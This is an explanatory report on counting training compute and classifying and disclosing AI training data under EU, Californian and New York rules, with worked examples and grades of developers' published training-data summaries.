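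Attention adds negligible compute when the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token, is much larger than a twelfth of the text length. A standard transformer layer of width w has about 12w² parameters, so a forward pass through it takes about 24w² operations per token. In a text of n tokens, attention adds an average of about 2wn operations per token, which is n/(12w) times as many.

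If the example model has a width of 12,000 and trains on texts of 8,000 tokens, attention adds 5.6 per cent to the training compute. That raises the training run from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold before the developer counts any synthetic data. With texts of 144,000 tokens, attention would double the compute.

Erben and colleagues checked the simple formula against a more detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5 per cent used texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25. They reasonably call the difference of about 6 per cent small, but it could put a developer who appears to be 4 per cent below the threshold above it.

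Software that counts operations can make the same omission. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its counting tool left out the multiplications in attention, so the compute of the affected runs had to be recalculated.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, so a developer has to count the compute used for generation as well as for updates. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score better than the rest of the group.

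*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) breaks down the compute used in one GRPO step. Generating the answers takes two operations per parameter per token. The software then runs the answers through the model again to record each token's probability, and through a reference model, usually an earlier copy, to keep the new model from drifting too far. Each of these passes takes another two operations per parameter per token, and the update takes the usual six. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, updates make up about 53 per cent of the total.

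Updates can take a far smaller share of the compute when the model works on long tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment on an agent model with 8 billion parameters, in which generation took 89 per cent of the compute and updates took 11 per cent. The model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on, partly because the software dropped any group of attempts that all received the same score, since there was nothing to learn from comparing them.

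Models waste even more compute on hard problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts all the failed attempts before a correct answer as part of the compute needed to produce it. If the model needs 50 attempts of equal length, generating them takes 100 operations per parameter for each token of the answer it keeps, compared with six for training on that answer once.

Researchers do not agree on which compute to report. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts generation, the reference model's pass and the updates. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) also includes generation, but *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts only updates. So does *Planner-R1* (2025), because VERL, the training software it used, does not report compute for anything else. Counting only updates may be enough for comparing similar training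 methods, but a developer who reported that number in a notification could leave out most of the training compute.

The European Commission does not set out separate rules for reinforcement learning. But the answers a model generates during this training are private synthetic data, so the developer should count the forward passes that produced them, including those for discarded answers. The reference model's forward pass should also count under the general rule, because it affects the update. Training a reward model does not count. The annex does not specify whether to count the compute used to run a reward model to score the answers, although this also contributes to the trained model's capabilities.

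Suppose the example developer used no synthetic data in pre-training but then ran a reinforcement-learning stage that updated the model on 100 billion tokens. The updates would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting only them would bring the total to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the updates took the same share of the stage's compute as in *Divergent Paths*, the whole stage would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

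Erben and colleagues give a more extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move. They would count the search even under their narrower test, because the positions depended on how well the system was playing at the time.

Tülu 405B, an open model that its developers tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, is at the other extreme. Erben and colleagues estimate that the updates and the reference model's passes took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training compute. The tuning still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, but leaving it out would not visibly change the compute total.

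### Where the utilisation figure comes from

Utilisation is the hardest number in the hardware formula to determine. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. With the example's chips and training time, that range gives 4.9 × 10^24 to 1.47 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples, which would give about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP here. A developer should use the utilisation it measured.

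The developer also has to know how its software measured utilisation. Engineers often calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations each token should theoretically need, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the developer puts this percentage into the hardware formula, it multiplies by the peak speed again and gets back the architecture estimate. *Planner-R1* used this reverse calculation to recover its compute totals from VERL's utilisation figures. When utilisation is calculated this way, the two methods will agree even if the theoretical count is wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that the total is right.

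A utilisation figure measured by the chips would be a better check, but it would include work that the Commission excludes. To save memory, developers often delete the activations from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds another forward pass, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. The measured total would be 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to subtract the repeated work to get 9.6 × 10^24.

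Another problem is that current tools cannot separate the utilisation of several programs running on one chip. Even so, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

### The American wording

The American statutes give much less detail on how to count compute. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Neither this definition nor New York's copy of it includes a formula, an error margin or a list of exclusions.

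The California and New York laws count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU Act counts only floating-point ones. A company that trained a model partly with integer arithmetic might therefore argue in Europe that those operations fall outside the total, but it could not argue this in California or New York.

Earlier American legislation had separate rules for models derived from other models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's original RAISE Act also covered models made by spending at least $5 million to distill a frontier model. The wording that California and New York now share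 has no separate test for distilled models.

The largest open question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose the example model and the model that generated its data each had ten times as many parameters. Training would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and generating the synthetic data would take another 2 × 10^25. The total under the Commission's method would be 1.16 × 10^26, above the American threshold of 10^26. But a company could argue that it generated the data before the "original training run" began, so its total for California is only 9.6 × 10^25. That argument would be much weaker if the model had generated the same text during reinforcement learning, because the statute expressly counts compute for that stage.

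## Sorting the training data into classes

To count compute, the developer in the running example needed only one fact about its data, that the model trained on 8 trillion tokens. To declare the data, it also has to know what those tokens are and how it got them.

Developers and regulators sort training data by four properties. Source is how the developer obtained the data, such as by crawling websites or buying a licence. Medium is the form of the data, such as text or video. Legal status covers copyright, licences and whether the data contains personal information. Hazard is the harm a model could help someone do after learning from the data.

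Every item can be classified on all four. Suppose the developer's crawler copies a recorded lecture about a virus from a university website. The lecture is crawled data by source and video by medium. Someone probably holds copyright in it, it contains personal data about the lecturer, and the slides may include hazardous measurements. Listing the lecture only as "crawled" would leave out everything except its source.

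### Source classes

The EU's source classes come from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table lists them beside the closest of the twelve items in California's AB 2013.

| Source class in the EU template | What belongs in it | Closest items in AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether they are entirely in the public domain |
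| Licensed private datasets | Data under a commercial licence from rightsholders or their representatives | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Other private datasets | Non-public data from third parties without such a licence | Sources or owners |
| Crawled web data | Material that the developer, or someone working for it, collected from websites | Sources or owners; period of collection |
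| User data | Data from people's use of the developer's products, such as email, social media or chatbots | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Output of another AI model, made by or for the developer for training | Whether the developer used synthetic data generation |
| Other | Anything else, such as books the developer scanned or labels from workers it hired | Types of data points, including labels |

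Two identical sets of web pages can belong to different classes, depending on how the developer obtained them. A developer that downloads a snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has used a public dataset. If the developer's own crawler had collected the same pages, they would be crawled data.

User data excludes material that users license to the developer commercially and customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. Synthetic data excludes existing data that AI has cleaned or enriched, for example by writing descriptions of photographs.

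A developer following AB 2013 answers a list of questions about its datasets rather than putting each one into a single class, and one dataset can be relevant to several questions. Some questions concern legal status directly, such as whether the datasets contain anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. The EU template has no such question about the data as a whole. It mentions personal data and copyrighted content only as things a developer might describe in public datasets too small to list, or in private datasets that are not publicly known.

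### Medium and size

The developer reports the total size of its data for each medium by choosing one of three bands.

| Medium | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
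| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are so wide that the example developer's 8 trillion tokens fall in the same band as 2 billion would. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the middle band for text corresponds to anything from 1.2 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider could not use the band to check a compute figure.

The bands also combine all the source classes. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require developers to disclose how much data came from each source. Developers still need those amounts for their own records, and an inspector would want to see them.

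Speech counts as audio, but the soundtrack of a video counts as video. A developer that transcribes podcasts and trains only on the transcripts would presumably report text, because the developer measures the data after pre-processing. The summary might then show no audio, even though the model was trained on transcripts of thousands of people's recorded conversations.

### Building the inventory

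Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 sets out a sorting procedure. A sensible first step is to list every dataset used at any stage, from pre-training to the last round of fine-tuning. Building the list from the files that the training software read is safer than using purchase records, because an engineer may have added data that was not purchased. Retrieved documents belong on the list only if the model is also trained on them.

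For each dataset, the developer should record:

- who collected it, how and when
- its medium and the licence that applies
- any personal or hazardous content it is known to contain
- its size before and after filtering
- how many times the model trained on it

The European Commission treats a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection, and filtering a collection does not turn it into a new one. If the example developer downloaded a public dataset of 3 trillion tokens and kept the best third, it would still have one public dataset, now of 1 trillion tokens.

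When a dataset fits two classes, the developer chooses the more relevant one and reports the dataset only there. Suppose a company that runs a social network uses a crawler to collect its members' public posts for training. It could classify the posts as crawled data, but user data fits better because the template lists social media among the services that produce it. The choice affects what members learn, because the summary includes a question about whether the developer trained on data from its own services.

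Text that a contractor generates for the developer counts as synthetic data, but a free public dataset of AI-written text counts as a public dataset. AI-written pages that the crawler happens to collect seem to remain crawled data. The synthetic class therefore includes only text generated for the developer to train on, which may be much less than all the AI-written text in the training data.

Publishing the synthetic text might remove the compute used to generate it from the compute total, but the text would stay in the same class, because the public class covers only collections that a third party compiled.

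Reinforcement learning data is harder to classify. The template's synthetic class covers the output of "another AI model", and its "other" class includes data that people generate during reinforcement learning. When the model being trained writes an answer and a program grades it, the answer doesn't fit either description well. Since the compute rules appear to treat such answers as private synthetic data, the developer would do best to use that label in both places and explain why.

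### Filtered and repeated data

Suppose the developer sorts its 8 trillion tokens as in the table below. The last two columns show what happens if it considers the licensed data its best material and trains on it four times instead of once.

| Source class | Tokens in the dataset (trillions) | Share | Tokens processed with licensed data repeated (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web data | 5.0 | 62.5% | 5.0 | 54.3% |
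| Public datasets | 1.0 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 10.9% |
| Licensed | 0.4 | 5% | 1.6 | 17.4% |
| User data | 0.3 | 3.75% | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 10.9% |
| Other | 0.3 | 3.75% | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| Total | 8.0 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |

Repetition more than triples the licensed share. It also raises the training run's compute from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold even before the developer adds the compute used to generate synthetic data.

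The template has no explicit rule on repeated tokens, but the developer measures the data after pre-processing and before training, which suggests counting each token once. The developer would therefore report 8 trillion tokens as the size of its data and use 9.2 trillion to calculate its compute. Both figures would be correct, but a regulator who calculated compute from the first would conclude that the model was below the threshold.

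Filtering causes a similar mismatch. All 5 trillion synthetic tokens the developer generated count towards compute, but only the 1 trillion it kept count towards the dataset's size.

Removing duplicates can also change each class's share of the data. Suppose 0.1 trillion tokens of licensed news articles also appear in the crawl. Deleting the crawled copies would shrink the crawled class by 2 per cent, while deleting the licensed copies would shrink the licensed class by 25 per cent. A developer that wanted to look as if it paid for more of its data would keep the licensed copies. Developers should therefore decide which copies to keep before they see the totals, and write the rule down.

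Shares make sense only within one medium, because tokens of text can't be added to hours of video. AB 2013 refers to the number of "data points" without defining the term. The example developer has 8 billion data points if each is a document of 1,000 tokens, but 8 trillion if each is a token. Recording documents and bytes as well as tokens would let the developer report a count under either definition.

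### A copyrighted book in a public dataset

The European Commission warns that a public dataset may not be free to use, because its content can still be subject to licences, some of which prohibit training.

Suppose a group of volunteers scans 100,000 recent novels without permission, mixes them with manuals and forum posts, and releases the collection under an open licence. The volunteers cannot license rights they never had. A developer that checks only the label on the download page will wrongly record the whole collection as openly licensed.

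At about 130,000 tokens each, the novels make up 13 billion tokens. Suppose the whole collection comes to 25 billion after filtering. The EU template requires the developer to list a public dataset individually only if it is "large", meaning more than 3 per cent of all the public data used in that medium. The example developer has 1 trillion tokens of public text, so the cut-off is 30 billion. The developer can therefore cover the collection in a general description of its smaller datasets, without naming it.

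The developer may not split a dataset to get below the cut-off for listing. Even if the collection were large enough to list, the summary would give its name and a link, and a novelist would have to search the collection for her book herself. Her book would make up about one part in 8 million of the public data.

California's question about copyright would not help her much either. The developer would have to answer yes, as would almost anyone who trains on web pages, since most such pages contain copyrighted text.

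Sorting by source works on whole datasets because the data in each one was usually obtained in the same way. Legal status can differ between documents in the same dataset, so a single legal label for the whole dataset is likely to be wrong for some of them.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Executive Order 14110 used a simple hazard class when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes a finer classification, with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) that sort pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it. These levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

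| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Most biological data | No restrictions; optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Viral genomes and protein structures | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, persist in the environment or evade detection | Tests of which species a virus can infect | Accredited users, hardware keys and watermarks |
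| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Transmission rates for different variants | Approval for each use, within a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural strains | Sequences with notes on which changes increase transmission | Pre-screening, with further monitoring in the same kind of environment |

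In a trusted research environment, scientists send their code to the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. Training a large model would need far more computing power than these environments usually have, and the environment might have to keep the trained weights as well as the data.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of data matters. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers who proposed the levels later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity.

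These experiments support restricting viral sequences, which are mostly in BDL-1, but they don't show that the higher levels are in the right order. The ranking assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a model than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if large models can learn enough that way.

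The proposal covers only newly created data. Researchers would classify an experiment before collecting any data, a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the researchers could appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would turn the broad descriptions into precise rules that specify virus families and amounts of data. Until then, two careful scientists could assign the same dataset to different levels, because the current definitions depend on what someone can "reasonably" expect a model to learn.

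Strict controls could also slow the response to a new disease, a concern raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exception seems necessary, though it would release the data when many people were producing more of it.

The levels show how little a general-purpose developer's source classes reveal about hazard. Suppose the public datasets in the example include 2 billion tokens of viral genomes. These are 0.2 per cent of the public data and 0.025 per cent of all the training data, and nothing in the source inventory would flag them.

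### Can developers classify their own data?

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on 8 October 2026 about how the largest developers handle personal data, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). The ICO began with 11 companies but paused its work with X.AI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. It lists the other ten as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

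TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that the regulator found companies gave little information about which categories of personal data they used. Some notices said only that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Many did not make clear whether they applied to the company's users or to people whose data came from elsewhere, which is the basic distinction between user data and the other source classes. Companies also failed to give specific reasons for using each type of personal data at each stage of development.

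A company that knows exactly what data it has might still prefer to say little, so a vague notice does not prove ignorance. The National Law Review reports a stronger finding, that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contain personal data. If that is right, those developers could not confidently answer even California's yes-or-no item.

"Special category" data is the legal term for sensitive information such as health, religion or sexual orientation. According to TLT, the ICO considers developers likely to be processing such data unless they can demonstrate that their datasets contain none. A developer therefore needs evidence to declare "none" for this class, and not having meant to collect the data is no defence.

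The law firm Hunton reports that the ICO accepts that sensitive data can be hard to identify, but doesn't excuse developers on that ground. Developers need a specific legal condition to use this data, and the ICO thinks the available conditions are unlikely to cover all of it in a training set. Where no condition applies, the ICO recommends that developers avoid collecting the data or filter it out, which requires them to identify it.

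Classification can also matter after training. In the ICO's view, a model may itself contain personal data if someone could use it to single out a person, link records about them or extract their information. It would decide this case by case. A developer that mislabelled its training data might therefore also be wrong about which laws apply to the finished model.

All ten companies have made or promised changes, and several now publish separate privacy notices about training. The ICO concedes that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. Better notices will help people understand what companies do, but they won't make it easier to sort a web crawl into classes.

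### How fine should the classes be?

Coarse classes are easy to apply because the developer can label a whole dataset at once. But a class such as "crawled web data" can include newspapers, medical forums, pirated books and virus genomes. A novelist, a patient and a biosecurity official would all need more precise classes.

Finer classes require the developer to examine individual documents, but this takes little compute. Running a classifier with 1 billion parameters over the example's 5 trillion crawled tokens would take about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for training.

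The classifier's mistakes are a bigger problem. If each document is 1,000 tokens long, the crawl contains 5 billion documents. Suppose one in a thousand contains sensitive health information, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 4.75 million sensitive documents and miss 250,000. It would also flag about 50 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged documents would be sensitive.

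The developer could delete everything the classifier flagged, but it would lose 50 million usable documents, many of them probably ordinary medical writing. Checking the flagged documents by hand at one a minute would take about 900,000 hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. Either way, the 250,000 documents the classifier missed would still be in the dataset.

Checking a random sample takes much less work. If staff read 100,000 documents and found 100 with sensitive health information, the developer could estimate that the crawl contained about 5 million such documents. That estimate would be enough to reject a claim that the crawl contained none and to decide whether a better filter was worth building, but it would not show whether a particular patient's medical history was included.

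## Filing the declaration, and what has been filed so far

The developer in the running example has counted 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP of compute and sorted 8 trillion tokens of training data into classes. If it sells the model in Europe and California, it reports these facts in four documents, only two of which are public.

| Document | Who can read it | Compute | Training data | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
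| EU notification | European Commission | Estimated total | Not required | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| EU technical file | AI Office, on request | Yes | Yes | Kept up to date |
| EU public summary | Anyone | No | By source class | By the day the model goes on the EU market |
| California AB 2013 notice | Anyone | No | Twelve items | Before release |

Neither public document has to include the compute total, so outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to announce or on their own estimates.

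### The European public summary

Under the European Commission's explanatory notice, the developer must post the summary in a clearly visible place on its official website and beside the model wherever the model is available, such as on a download platform. The EU keeps no central register of summaries.

The developer first identifies itself and the model on the form, and gives the languages in the data and the date it last collected data. It then describes each source class in turn. Finally, it describes how it respected website owners' objections to text and data mining, and what it did to remove illegal material such as child sexual abuse images.

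Data from the developer's own crawler needs the most detail. The developer names the crawler, gives the months it ran, and explains how it treated paywalls, passwords and robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. The developer also lists the top 10 per cent of crawled domains by amount of content taken.

If the example developer's crawler collected text from 10 million domains, the developer would list 1 million of them. A small or medium-sized company lists 5 per cent of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so with the same crawl it would list 1,000, or one in 10,000. The cap of 1,000 applies to any such company that crawls more than 20,000 domains.

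Each entry is a bare domain such as "example.com". If a novelist's books were crawled from a large file-sharing site, the list would show the site's domain but not her name. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list.

The list of domains covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. A Common Crawl snapshot counts as a public dataset, so the developer gives its name and a link but lists no domains. A website owner could still look for her site in the snapshot if the developer has identified which one it used.

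### Updates and older models

A developer that keeps training its model on new data has to keep the summary current. The European Commission expects an update every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change.

Suppose the example developer releases its model on 1 March 2027 and trains it further each month on fresh web pages. It should update the summary by about 1 September. If it answered "no" to the question about user data but starts training on customers' conversations in April, it should update the summary right away. The Commission does not define "materially significant", but changing that answer to "yes" surely qualifies. Each update carries a date and links to earlier versions, so readers can see what changed.

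One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them, but the developer has to name each model. When a developer builds a new version of a model already on sale using different data, the new summary covers only the added data and links to the original summary.

Developers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary. They may leave out information that they cannot find despite their best efforts, or that would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap in the summary. For example, a company that deleted its crawl logs in 2023 could say so and omit the domain list. The notice gives no such allowance for newer models, whose developers knew they would need the records.

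### The confidential file

The technical file is the only one of the four documents that contains both the compute total and the facts needed to check it. The EU AI Act requires the developer to record the compute, the number of parameters, the number of data points and where the data came from. An official reading the example developer's file could calculate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP from the size of the model and its data, and ask why the stated total is 1.16 × 10^25. The difference is the compute used to generate synthetic text, which does not appear in the public summary.

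According to the European Commission, the developer keeps the file and hands it over only when the AI Office requests it, and national authorities have to request it through the AI Office. Developers send documents through a secure system called EU SEND, which the Commission also uses for notifications that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

Because of the exemption for openly licensed models without systemic risk, their developers may have no official record of training compute. The missing record matters least for these models, unless a model is just below the threshold or its developer has miscounted the compute.

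### The Californian notice

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to post a public "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites, covering the twelve items listed in the law. Developers can give the number of data points in general ranges.

The European and Californian documents overlap, but neither can replace the other. AB 2013 would require the example developer to explain how its datasets serve the purpose of the system, which the EU form does not cover, but it does not mention the list of domains that the EU form requires. The Californian law has no standard form, so two companies can cover the same twelve items in ways that are hard to compare. It also sets no penalty of its own, unlike the EU AI Act.

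### How far trade secrets limit disclosure

Developers compete partly on their choice of data, and a full list of datasets with their sizes would help a rival copy the recipe. The European Commission dealt with this by asking for different amounts of detail about different sources:

- For public datasets, the developer names each large one, because anyone can already download it.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to state that it has such licences and which media they cover.
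- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- For synthetic data, it names the model that generated the data if that model is on the market. If it used an unreleased model of its own, it describes that model, including its training data where rightsholders need this.

The developer never has to give the proportions in which it mixed these sources.

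The Commission asks for little information about licensed data on the grounds that rightsholders signed the contracts and so already know about it. This reasoning works for a newspaper that sold its archive, but less well for a novelist whose publisher licensed her books as part of a catalogue, because she may never have seen the contract.

Without the rule about unreleased models, a developer could train a private model on pirated books, use it to generate a trillion tokens, train the public model on those, and declare only synthetic data. But the description is required only "if known", so a company that bought its synthetic text could say it does not know.

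AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over the law in federal court in December 2025. xAI argued that its datasets' sources and sizes and its data-cleaning methods are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and is too vague for a company to know how much it must reveal.

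xAI's vagueness complaint weakens its property complaint, because if "high-level summary" is as vague as xAI claims, a company could comply with a few general sentences that reveal nothing valuable. xAI's best answer is that a company can't safely rely on the lenient reading, since a court might later adopt the strict one. The First Amendment argument doesn't depend on either reading, but American courts have often allowed laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products.

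In March 2026, the judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the notice would expose any. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### Grading the first summaries

Very few providers complied in the months after the European duty took effect in August 2025. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model.

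According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not reply. In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including through the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

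Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests two motives for the delay. Nobody could be fined until August 2026, so each company could wait for another to publish first. Companies may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data. The second motive is harder to reconcile with the trade-secret argument, because data that every company uses is hardly secret. The proportions in which each company mixes that data might be secret, but the form does not ask for them.

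To grade the documents, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the EU form into 242 small checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and, separately, whether it gave contact details. Each check belongs to one of six criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The information is unambiguous | Transparency |
| Completeness | Nothing necessary is missing | Transparency |
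| Consistency | Terms and format stay the same | Transparency |
| Correctness | The information is accurate and reliable | Transparency |
| Accessibility | People can find and use the document | Usefulness |
| Comprehension | The intended readers can understand it | Usefulness |

An assessor scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. A second person reviews the scores. The two recorded no disagreements, but the reviewer worked from the first assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than two independent gradings would have been.

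| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Apertus is a family of open models from Switzerland. Its developers published their summary as a PDF alongside the models and filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. They lost a few points for including irrelevant material. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers that had published labelled summaries, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing. It accepted the criticisms and promised to address them in its next summary.

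Microsoft's document for Phi-4 resembles the EU form, but its section numbers don't match and parts are missing, including the whole section on user data. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored 3.7 per cent for transparency about public datasets and zero for crawled data.

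Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and it never called this document one. The comparison illustrates good and bad answers, but it does not show that Microsoft broke the law.

The overall percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers combined the section scores. They describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but a plain average of the published figures gives different results. SmolLM3 would get about 70 per cent for usefulness instead of 86, and Bielik about 83 instead of 71, which reverses their order. The reported totals probably give more weight to sections with more checks. Apertus stays near the top and Phi-4 at the bottom with either method.

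More fundamentally, the assessors saw only the documents and did not compare the answers with the training data, so "correctness" here means that an answer looks right for its field. Apertus scored 100 per cent for transparency about user data because its developers stated that they had used none, which meant the remaining questions did not apply. A false statement would have earned the same score. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form asks very little.

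### What the leading laboratories filed

Many more summaries appeared as the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which includes Blankvoort and Pandit, had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab had graded 38 of them and believed that another 20 models should have had a summary but did not. Most grades were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

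Each of Anthropic's summaries identifies the model it covers and when that model went on the market. Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, and AI Accountability Lab found that these often reveal real differences. But the summaries don't name the websites Anthropic crawled. Reddit sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a Reddit user could not tell from the summary whether that happened. Anthropic also wrote that it collected "some data" up to a certain date, which leaves unclear when it collected the rest.

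Google grouped its models into broad families and published one document per family, even where the models and their training differed significantly. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its other model documentation. It published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary could cover both if they were trained on the same data, but OpenAI would still have to name Sol in it.

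AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, but not which of its dated snapshots, so nobody could look up whether a given page was included. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners cannot block it by name. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the form has a section for illegal content.

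The missing domain lists are the clearest failure, because the form requires them and developers can easily make them from their crawl logs. Vague wording is harder to judge, because the Commission asked for a narrative summary and left developers to decide how precise it should be.

By 2 December 2026, the count had doubled. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64, and 46 models that it believes should have one. Some of its grades are:

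| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

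The best grades still go mostly to small developers, many of them European and committed to open data. A company that trains on a few public datasets has less to describe or hide, so its good grade may reflect simpler data as much as greater honesty.

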